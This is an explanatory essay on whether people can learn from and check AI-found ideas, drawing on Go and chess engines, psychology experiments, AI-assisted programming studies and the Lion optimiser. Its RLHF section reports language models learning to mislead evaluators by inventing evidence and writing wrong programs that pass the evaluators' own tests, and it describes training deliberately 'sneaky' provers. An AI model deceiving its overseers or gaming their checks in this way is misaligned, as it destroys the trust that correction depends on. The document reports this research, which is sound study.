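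Fifteen titled chess players also compared the two kinds of explanation. They preferred the new method's explanations in 60% of 232 judgements, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. The researchers did not test whether reading the explanations helped players find good moves in new positions. The features also may not match the engine's reasons for choosing a move. For now, a player may learn more from a well-chosen set of an engine's moves than from a language model's explanation of them.

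## Records of what Go and chess players learned from engines

Chess players had perfect moves without explanations decades before AlphaZero. An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of best play, and how many moves it takes, for every legal position with a given small set of pieces. A computer builds one without using plans or principles. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

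In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson made such a table for queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a fairly easy win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table's defence. Perfect play would have won his starting position in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within 50, the point at which a player can claim a draw if there has been no capture or pawn move. The table often moved the rook away from its king, which human defenders avoid because a queen can easily attack both pieces at once. After studying the ending, Browne tried again from a different 31-move position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

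Browne had learned something general, since the second position was different and he had no table to consult during play. But he took 19 more moves than necessary to win, so his play was still much less efficient than the table's.

Thompson's computer analysis showed in the 1980s that two bishops win against a knight, in up to 66 moves, even from a set-up that chess theorists had long thought the knight's side could draw. John Roycroft, an expert on endgames, then tried to master the ending using Thompson's results, but did not succeed even after long study.

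In 1992 Jan Timman's game against Jonathan Speelman at Linares adjourned in a position that could lead to this ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. Speelman had no table to consult, so Timman only had to play well enough to beat a human defender.

The English grandmaster John Nunn did the most to turn endgame tables into ideas that players could use. His three books, published between 1992 and 1995, covered rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights. He paid special attention to positions where having to move is a disadvantage, since a player can aim to reach one when it is the opponent's turn. Readers can use that advice without remembering any particular line.

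Nunn could therefore explain parts of the tables and pass on something others could reuse, but he chose which positions to explain. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position in which a rook and knight need 243 moves to beat two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would understand those moves no better than a beginner.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go has far too many positions for a tablebase, so engines can only estimate who is winning.

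*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how professional Go changed after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It analyses more than 5.8 million moves, drawn from the first 60 moves of each game in a set played between 1950 and 2021.

To measure a move's quality, the researchers had the open-source engine KataGo choose a move in the same position, then estimate the player's chance of winning after each move. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's move 52%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the database and subtracted its move number from 60, so earlier departures scored higher.

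The quality of Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Games also began to depart from known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move to depart from a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, but afterwards the gap was 0.09 points. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11.

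These figures give limited support to the paper's suggestion that novelty drove the improvement. Novel moves improved more than familiar ones but were still no better, and each game has only one by this definition. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other moves, though an early novel move may have led to positions that players handled better.

### Copied moves and independent improvement

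Shin and colleagues then tested whether players had simply memorised the engines' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, which they examined because about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. It rose too for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence should be less useful.

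The researchers ran two further tests of novelty. When they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, games still departed from known sequences earlier. The result also held when they added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself to the database. They dated these moves just before AlphaGo's victory so that later copies would not count as new.

None of these tests rules out a more flexible kind of memorisation. Professionals studied with several engines, and a move that KataGo ranks second may be another engine's first choice. A whole-board position can be new even when one corner follows a sequence the player has memorised. Players can also prepare for an opponent's likely departures. 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what players could have seen in their own study.

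The researchers conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. That seems right, but players can improve independently without knowing why their moves are good. A professional who noticed that engines often invade corners early, and began doing so in new positions, could pass all these tests without being able to explain the invasion. Game records contain only moves, so they cannot show whether a player has understood an engine's idea or just picked up its habits.

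### Who gained, and at what stage of the game

Go players could see AlphaGo's moves well before they could use an engine themselves. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), made use of this delay by analysing 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Their play hardly improved after AlphaGo's victory, but it improved clearly after October 2017, when the open-source engine Leela Zero appeared. Tools built on such engines display several candidate moves, each with a winning chance and likely continuation. A player who disagrees can try another move and see how the engine would punish it.

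South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players who were serving when the engines appeared form a comparison group because they had little chance to use them. Their play did not improve significantly. After Leela Zero's release, the gap between a player's moves and the engine's shrank by 0.28 percentage points more among players with access than among those without. Military service itself doesn't seem to explain this, since players who served in 2015 did not fall behind in the same way.

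Leela Zero shows players a winning chance and a likely continuation. Shin and colleagues attribute the gain to seeing the engine's "reasoning process", but these outputs are not reasons. They help a player work out a reason by showing what happens after a different move. Players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, whereas DeepMind had published only a limited number of AlphaGo's games. The study therefore shows that interactive access helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from explanation and how much from extra practice.

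Players improved only in the first 50 moves, and from move 51 to move 140 they were no closer to the engine than before. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in nearly 25,000 games from 2015 to 2019. Over the first 30 moves, the average gap between players and Leela Zero fell by 0.76 percentage points, or about 30%. An earlier program that was weaker than professionals produced no such gain, so having a computer to practise against was not enough.

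Players below the median age of about 27 gained 0.203 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. These averages imply a difference of roughly 0.02 points a move over moves 31 to 180, about a tenth of the difference in the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most where there are many possible moves and players have relied on rules of thumb. But opening positions also recur most often, so they are the easiest to memorise.

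Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the best ones, who had less room to improve. But *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best players changed their openings more. It tracked the first eight moves in each corner of the board across nearly 70,000 games. The four most common corner patterns made up 8–13% of the total each year before 2017, and their share then rose to 37%. By 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 67% of those used by the top tenth of players and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth.

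Choi and colleagues argue that top players learned more because engines do not explain their moves, and working out what the moves mean takes expertise. That is plausible, but top players may also have memorised more. The study found that players now spend less time on corner patterns and more on the later game, which would fit with recalling moves prepared at home.

Corners could become more alike while whole games became more novel because players can combine a few standard corners in many ways and break off a pattern at different points. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says the main lesson of the engines was that players can stop any pattern early if a move elsewhere on the board matters more. A player can state that idea in words and apply it to an unfamiliar position, so it is better evidence of understanding than the spread of any particular pattern.

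### Training with chess computers

Chess players began training with machines long before the machines could beat grandmasters. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who mostly could not until about 1989. Western players improved first, and Soviet players partly caught up after they gained access. Only players weaker than the machines of the time benefited, and those with few human opponents nearby benefited more. Players also improved more with White, the side for which early chess computers gave better practice.

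Players with access to chess computers became worse at exploiting human blunders, probably because the computers rarely made that kind of mistake. Part of the skill they gained by training against computers did not carry over to games against people.

More recent studies suggest that elite players improved too. Bilalic and Vaci analysed 2.8 million decisions in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* and found that play improved substantially in the late 1990s, when powerful personal computers and the internet spread, and again when neural networks entered chess engines. With Graf, they later examined more than 11.6 million decisions in *Computers and chess masters* (2026). These records also don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement at the board and how much from better preparation at home.

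Ratings are even less informative, because they depend on results against other rated players and need not rise if everyone improves equally. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found that after much stronger engines became freely available in autumn 2020, the share of drawn games had risen about four percentage points by the end of 2021, but the distribution of ratings had hardly changed.

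### Moves that players cannot explain

Some of the best Go players admit that they do not understand all of the engines' moves. A forum post by towforce (2026), *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which a top player, Kim, says that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, compares the new style of play to copying from an answer key. Such remarks show gaps in understanding that game records leave out, though players may be able to use a move's idea before they can put it into words.

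How often players match an engine's moves is a poor measure of copying. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. By comparison, about 40% of the professional moves in the 1950–2021 records matched KataGo's choice. The two figures probably cover different stages of the game, and in some positions any professional would find the best move.

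In 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Morse's account suggests that memory and judgement both mattered. In the first game KataGo played a strange third move, and Shin became too defensive and later too aggressive. In the second they entered one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences in Go. Shin played it perfectly, Morse says, because he had memorised KataGo's answers. He won the third by 11.5 points, so he had lost only about 7 of his 18 points over the whole game, which no memorised opening could explain. But KataGo's special settings for handicap games were partly turned down, which may have made the match easier for him.

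Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo, but that KataGo was better at judging the positions they led to. Shin might foresee two quite different outcomes, winning by nine points or by eight, and be unable to tell which estimate was right. An engine can estimate the margin for any position a player studies at home, but remembering that estimate doesn't teach the player to judge the next position. This may be why professionals improved so much in the opening and so little in the middle game.

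### The flaw in KataGo

The clearest case of a person learning a strategy that a program found involves a way to beat KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions. When planning its moves, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.

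The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked only if KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule to prevent early passing and trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and surrounded the ring. KataGo did not protect the stones until it was too late to save them.

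This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It won about 96% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against an unprotected version that examined ten million positions per move, it won 72%. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program. An amateur would normally lose almost every such game, so his result hardly needs a control group, unlike the results of the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas. He had to adapt the strategy to different moves each time, which shows he could build working variants of it. The strategy also beats several other engines, which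 is some evidence that it can be reused. It was probably easy to learn because it has a single aim that can be stated in one sentence.

The flaw did not show in KataGo's record. KataGo had played millions of games against itself and had become far stronger than professionals, but these games evidently contained too few threatened rings of stones for it to learn to defend them. A good record is evidence about positions like those in the record, but an opponent looking for a weakness will choose other positions.

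The flaw also matters for the studies of professional Go, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo's estimates to score human moves. Large rings are rare in professional games, so the error should hardly affect the trend. The earlier study, which used Leela Zero, also found that winners' moves matched the engine's more closely than losers' moves did, so the scores are related to winning. But both studies measure agreement with an engine, which can misjudge moves.

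Attempts to repair KataGo have had limited success. Its developers added ring positions to its training, but Wang and colleagues found the underlying weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing the network with a different type, a transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy.

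One possible explanation of the flaw is that KataGo's original network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, which might cause it to lose track of stones that form a ring. The transformer can compare distant points directly, yet it had the same weakness, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Pelrine could use the strategy reliably even though nobody fully understood why it worked against KataGo.

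## Experiments on whether people can tell that they understand

Top Go players who say they do not understand an engine's moves are probably right. It is harder to know how far to trust experts who think they understand something. Mathematicians, physicists and engineers usually decide for themselves when they have explained a design, without any outside test.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

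In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their grasp of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, with a causal link between each step and the next.
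4. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the original scale.

People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their knowledge less when asked about national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

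People may overestimate their understanding because they answer an easier question than the one they hear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People may likewise mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing its mechanism. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI-made designs.

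A fall in someone's rating shows only that at least one of the two ratings was wrong. Writing out a causal chain is difficult, and people who fail at it may become too pessimistic about what they know. Comparing ratings with performance avoids this problem. When a group of people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, added the frame, pedals and chain to a sketch of a bicycle, 44% made a mistake that would have seriously impaired a real one. Most of those who got the chain wrong ran it around both wheels. People who rated their knowledge more highly tended to make fewer mistakes, but the correlation was only about 0.4.

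Keen cyclists did much better at this task, with an error rate of 9%. But expertise does not always make people better judges of their own understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics in general, but overrated their ability to explain topics related to what they had studied in depth. The paper attributes this to their failure to notice how much detail they had forgotten. If that is right, the problem should be worse for a mathematician who followed a proof years ago than for one who has just worked through it. It would give little reason to doubt Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample, since he wrote it while the counterexample was fresh in his mind.

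AI explanations may strengthen the illusion. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports this effect in an experiment that gave 102 university students information from a chatbot. Searching for explanations online has a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily look up, and that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep. If so, someone with a chatbot that will answer any question about a circuit might feel they understand the circuit before asking anything.

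### Explanations that win acceptance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers, which would limit the harm from false confidence. Participants made three sets of decisions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps with checking only if it makes people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

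Language models now write much longer explanations, and many show a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users have to decide whether to believe an answer with no guarantee that it is correct, and that these traces are one of the aids they can use to decide.

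In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and some saw the answer with a summary of the trace beside it. The people who saw summaries performed no differently from those who saw only the answer. A readable summary of the model's reasoning was evidently not enough to help, though this result does not rule out that a good explanation could.

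People also misjudge how well they do with an AI system's help. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports a study in which participants overestimated their scores by similar amounts whether they performed well or badly. The AI system scored higher alone than the people using it did, because they sometimes overrode correct advice as well as accepting incorrect advice. Telling people to be more sceptical would therefore not be enough, since they also need to know which answers to doubt.

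### Training for approval

The systems in these experiments need not have been trying to persuade anybody. Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict people's ratings, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A language model can raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

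*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of each happens. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF.

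For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they used a simpler substitute for human approval. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three easy tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

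| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging the reading answers. The programming evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

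The passages in the reading experiment ran to thousands of words, and nobody could read one properly in three minutes, which makes the result less alarming. Evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and the trained model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its story consistent. The programming result is more relevant to AI-made designs because evaluators could examine and run the whole program. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow them relied on their own tests, the kind the model had learned to pass. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

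Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and gave evaluators little time. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about today's models or about specialists who can spend weeks on a proof. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This difference is more likely to generalize than the exact rates are. However, developers can reward correctness only if they have some way of knowing which answers are correct.

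### Training for solutions that people can check

Another approach is to reward a model for being easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with school mathematics problems. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the *prover*, earns rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, which can include incorrect ones it accepted earlier, and the cycle repeats.

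As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had limited time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately. The same process that makes honest solutions easier to check therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, so developers must be sure which model they are using.

The helpful prover also gained only roughly half as much accuracy from this training as it would have from training for correct answers alone. That is a large loss on school mathematics, where developers can look up the answer, but it may be acceptable for a result that only people can judge.

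A small verifier may work best on solutions broken into many tiny steps, though, and these could be as baffling to read as McCune's proof about groups. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but not whether they could use a solution's idea on another problem.

### Programmers who build with AI

Two experiments from 2026 tested what people understood after using AI to write programs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, carried out through Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work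 out what code does and answer questions about the library's concepts.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

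Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they also did well. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own methods, the higher scores may reflect more curious programmers rather than better habits.

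Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing whether people understand a particular design. They had 54 computer science students make a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered twelve questions about their own code and extended the game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win.

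Students with the agent built better websites but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Those who reviewed and accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored higher than those who let edits through automatically, but lower than the average chatbot user. The agent also summarised its changes, and this did not close the gap, so reading an explanation may not be enough either.

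The agent users scored higher when their code was shorter and had fewer comments. This could be chance, since there were only 27 of them, or the stronger students may have asked for simpler code. But it is a reason to doubt that adding explanatory text makes a design easier to understand.

In both experiments people had some idea of what they had missed. Programmers who worked without AI reported learning more, and students who used the agent rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did. In Balepur and colleagues' study, individual ratings also correlated with measured understanding. This is the best evidence here for self-reports. Still, a student who has watched an agent write the code has an obvious reason to doubt their own understanding, and someone who has just read a fluent explanation may not.

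*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI reliably improves what people do with its help, but that its effects on what they can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. It suggests that these effects depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but treats this as unproven.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points to a similar split among 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces. A practice pattern associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for the leading international contests. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI when only one has learned anything, so the site's practice records alone may not show who has the skill.

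### Illusions of understanding in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) argue that scientists are vulnerable to the same mistake. They say that AI tools appeal to scientists as a way to overcome human limits on productivity and objectivity, but that, because of human limits, the tools can also lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* lists three forms of this illusion. Scientists may treat knowledge stored in the AI as their own, mistake the questions AI can study for all the questions worth asking, or believe that the AI is objective when it is not.

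This is an argument about risks, not an experiment on working scientists, but its starting point is plausible. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) had already used Keil's experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that this happens in science.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies to the general charge, though not specifically to Messeri and Crockett. Heck accepts that every scientific explanation is incomplete, but denies that this means scientists generally suffer from an illusion of understanding. Scientists who treat explanations as provisional and try to refute them know that their understanding has limits. Heck recommends preregistration (recording predictions and methods before seeing the data) and formal models, which force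 a scientist to state assumptions that a verbal explanation can leave vague.

A scientist can know that all explanations are provisional without knowing which part of a particular one is wrong, so this attitude alone gives little protection. Tools such as testing an explanation's predictions give more. For instance, Stokes and colleagues' account of halicin would have been in doubt if either of its predictions about other antibiotics had failed, however satisfying the account felt.

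Keil himself was fairly optimistic. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that scientists' explanations may be almost as patchy as laypeople's, yet science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on other people's understanding, as number theorists do with Fermat's Last Theorem. But with an AI-made design, every member of a team could assume that a colleague understands the difficult section, and a chatbot's fluent answers could keep them from finding out that nobody does.

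### Tests that detect false understanding

Self-reports may be better for comparing people than for deciding whether any of them understands enough. If everyone overrates their understanding by two points on a seven-point scale, the ratings will still rank people correctly. That would reconcile the correlation in Balepur and colleagues' study with the inflated scores that PsyPost describes. It also means that an expert's claim to understand one proof better than another deserves more trust than a claim to understand either fully.

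Asking people for a written explanation before they rate their understanding is an easy improvement, since it lets them discover gaps they had not noticed. But someone with access to AI can now get a good explanation without closing any gaps. Predictions are harder to copy if people have to make them without help, before anyone runs the check.

Badly chosen prediction questions can fail to reveal a lack of understanding, however. Balepur and colleagues gave students four types of question, and the agent users did clearly worse on all but one type, which was about what would happen if someone changed a snippet of their code. One of these questions was what would happen if the line that centred the page were removed. The students could see the snippet, so anyone who knew web programming could answer without understanding the rest of the website. A better question would be about a change whose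 effect depends on how several parts of the design work together, as when physicists fixed the mirrors in place in a simulated detector to find out whether their movement mattered.

Building a variant is a more demanding test, but its result depends on the quality of the original. In the same experiment, students with the agent extended their websites about as well as the others, but they had started from better code. Once the researchers allowed for this, the agent users did worse. A fair test would therefore have everyone modify the same design without the AI system that made it, and score the results.

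Researchers should also test people without AI when measuring what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. In the later stage, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Part of that difference may have existed beforehand, because people chose whether to ask for help. Even so, scores with AI were a poor guide to what its users could do alone.

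A delay should make the test even stricter, because a reader may be able to repeat an explanation an hour after reading it but not rebuild it a month later. These experiments provide little evidence on this, because Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks and Balepur and colleagues tested students in the same session. The gap between the two groups might have narrowed or widened later. To find out, researchers could bring participants back after a month and ask them to apply the same idea to a problem that looks quite different.

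## Case histories and tests of training methods invented by AI

Checking whether a training method works takes much longer than checking a website's reset button, which a programmer can do in seconds. Researchers have to train models with and without the method, repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck, and then do the same at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Many alignment proposals are training methods, so it matters whether people can learn why one works or only that it raised a score.

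### Lion, a short rule found by program search

A neural network learns by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At each step, software computes a *gradient*, which shows how raising each weight slightly would change the error. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

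Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, represented optimisers as short programs and searched for a better one. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a line inserted, deleted or changed, and discarded the oldest program. It scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes. The search seems to have been necessary, since the best of two million randomly generated programs was far worse than AdamW.

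Many programs that kept improving on the small models got worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the winners by testing programs on progressively larger tasks.

By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output, and software could delete them automatically. The winning program still looked strange after this, and people simplified it further. They could drop a hyperbolic cosine without changing anything, because the next step overwrote it. They also removed a step that took the arcsine of the gradient, and a limit on the gradient's size, because trials without them went just as well. Three other lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the number by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding its sign.

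Chen and colleagues also merged two averaging steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109, into one. The product of these constants is 0.997, but they rounded each constant before multiplying and got 0.99. As a result, the weight on old gradients decays about three times as fast in the published rule as in the program that the search found.

The result is Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and running average m, each step is:

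- u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
- w ← w − η(u + λw)
- m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. Apart from the decay, a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, because u is either 1 or −1.

Lion needs only one running average per weight, so it uses less memory than AdamW. It raised one image classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, Lion was no better at lowering the error in predicting text, although the models it trained did somewhat better on other tasks.

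At this stage, people had a three-line rule but no theory to explain it. Chen and colleagues' intuition was that taking signs adds noise, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They had some evidence for this, because an image classifier trained with the rule made more errors on its training data than one trained with AdamW, but fewer on new images.

### The constraint hidden in the rule

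Theorists later found that Lion minimises the error subject to a condition, which is that no weight may be larger than 1/λ in either direction. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that weights that start within this limit stay within it, and a reader can check this from the rule. One step turns w into (1 − ηλ)w − ηu. If w is no larger than 1/λ, the new weight is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

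The same algebra shows that if a weight starts outside the limit, its excess shrinks at every step to at most 1 − ηλ times its previous size. Plain gradient descent has no such limit, because a strong enough gradient can hold a weight at any size against the decay. Under Lion, the gradient's pull always has size 1, so it cannot hold a weight outside the limit.

The theory let people predict things that the trials had not shown. Chen and colleagues knew from experience that Lion needs a larger λ than AdamW, and explained this by its smaller learning rate, but they had no reason to expect a hard limit on the size of the weights. According to the theory, doubling λ halves that limit. In the program that the search found, λ was 0.4602, so no weight could settle beyond 2.17. If λ is so large that the best weights lie outside the limit, more training will never reach them.

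The theory also describes where training ends. Each weight either has a gradient of zero or sits at its limit with the gradient pushing it outwards. Proving that Lion gets there is awkward because the error can rise along the way. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives a quantity that always falls instead, if the steps are very small. Within the limits, and in the notation above, it is

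error + c × the sum of (|m| + λmw) over all the weights,

where c is a positive constant. No term in the sum can be negative, because λw is never larger than 1. A term is zero only if m is zero or the weight has reached its limit in the direction it is being pushed, which are the two possible endings.

The paper then applies this analysis to Muon, an optimiser that people designed. Lion replaces each number with its sign, and Muon does something similar to a whole matrix, making it stretch its inputs equally in every direction. The same reasoning shows that Muon limits how much each weight matrix can stretch an input. Theorists used what they had learned from a machine-found rule to explain a human-designed one, which is a good result on the hardest of the four tests.

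The theory explains what Lion computes, but people still can't explain why it beats AdamW on images, an advantage known only from experiments. The theory guarantees that, after K steps, the distance from a solution (measured in a particular way) shrinks in proportion to √d/K^¼, where d is the number of weights. The guarantee for plain gradient descent depends on K in the same way, so this gives no reason to prefer Lion. For a network with a billion weights, √d is about 32,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be much use in predicting real training.

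Lion was easy to analyse partly because its pieces were familiar. Researchers had already used signs of gradients in hand-made optimisers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, also credits Lion's compact form for this, but warns that rules found on small models need careful checking at full scale. Researchers have tried to make the results of later searches easy to analyse too. *OPTScientist* (2026) restricts its search to a special programming language, because programs found by unrestricted search are often invalid and hard to audit. The language can express most known mechanisms, though it may exclude ones that nobody has thought of.

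### A learning rule stored in a network

Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement learning rule and found one that can't be written in three lines. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. Under most hand-written rules, the agent predicts how much reward will follow and shifts towards actions that do better than predicted.

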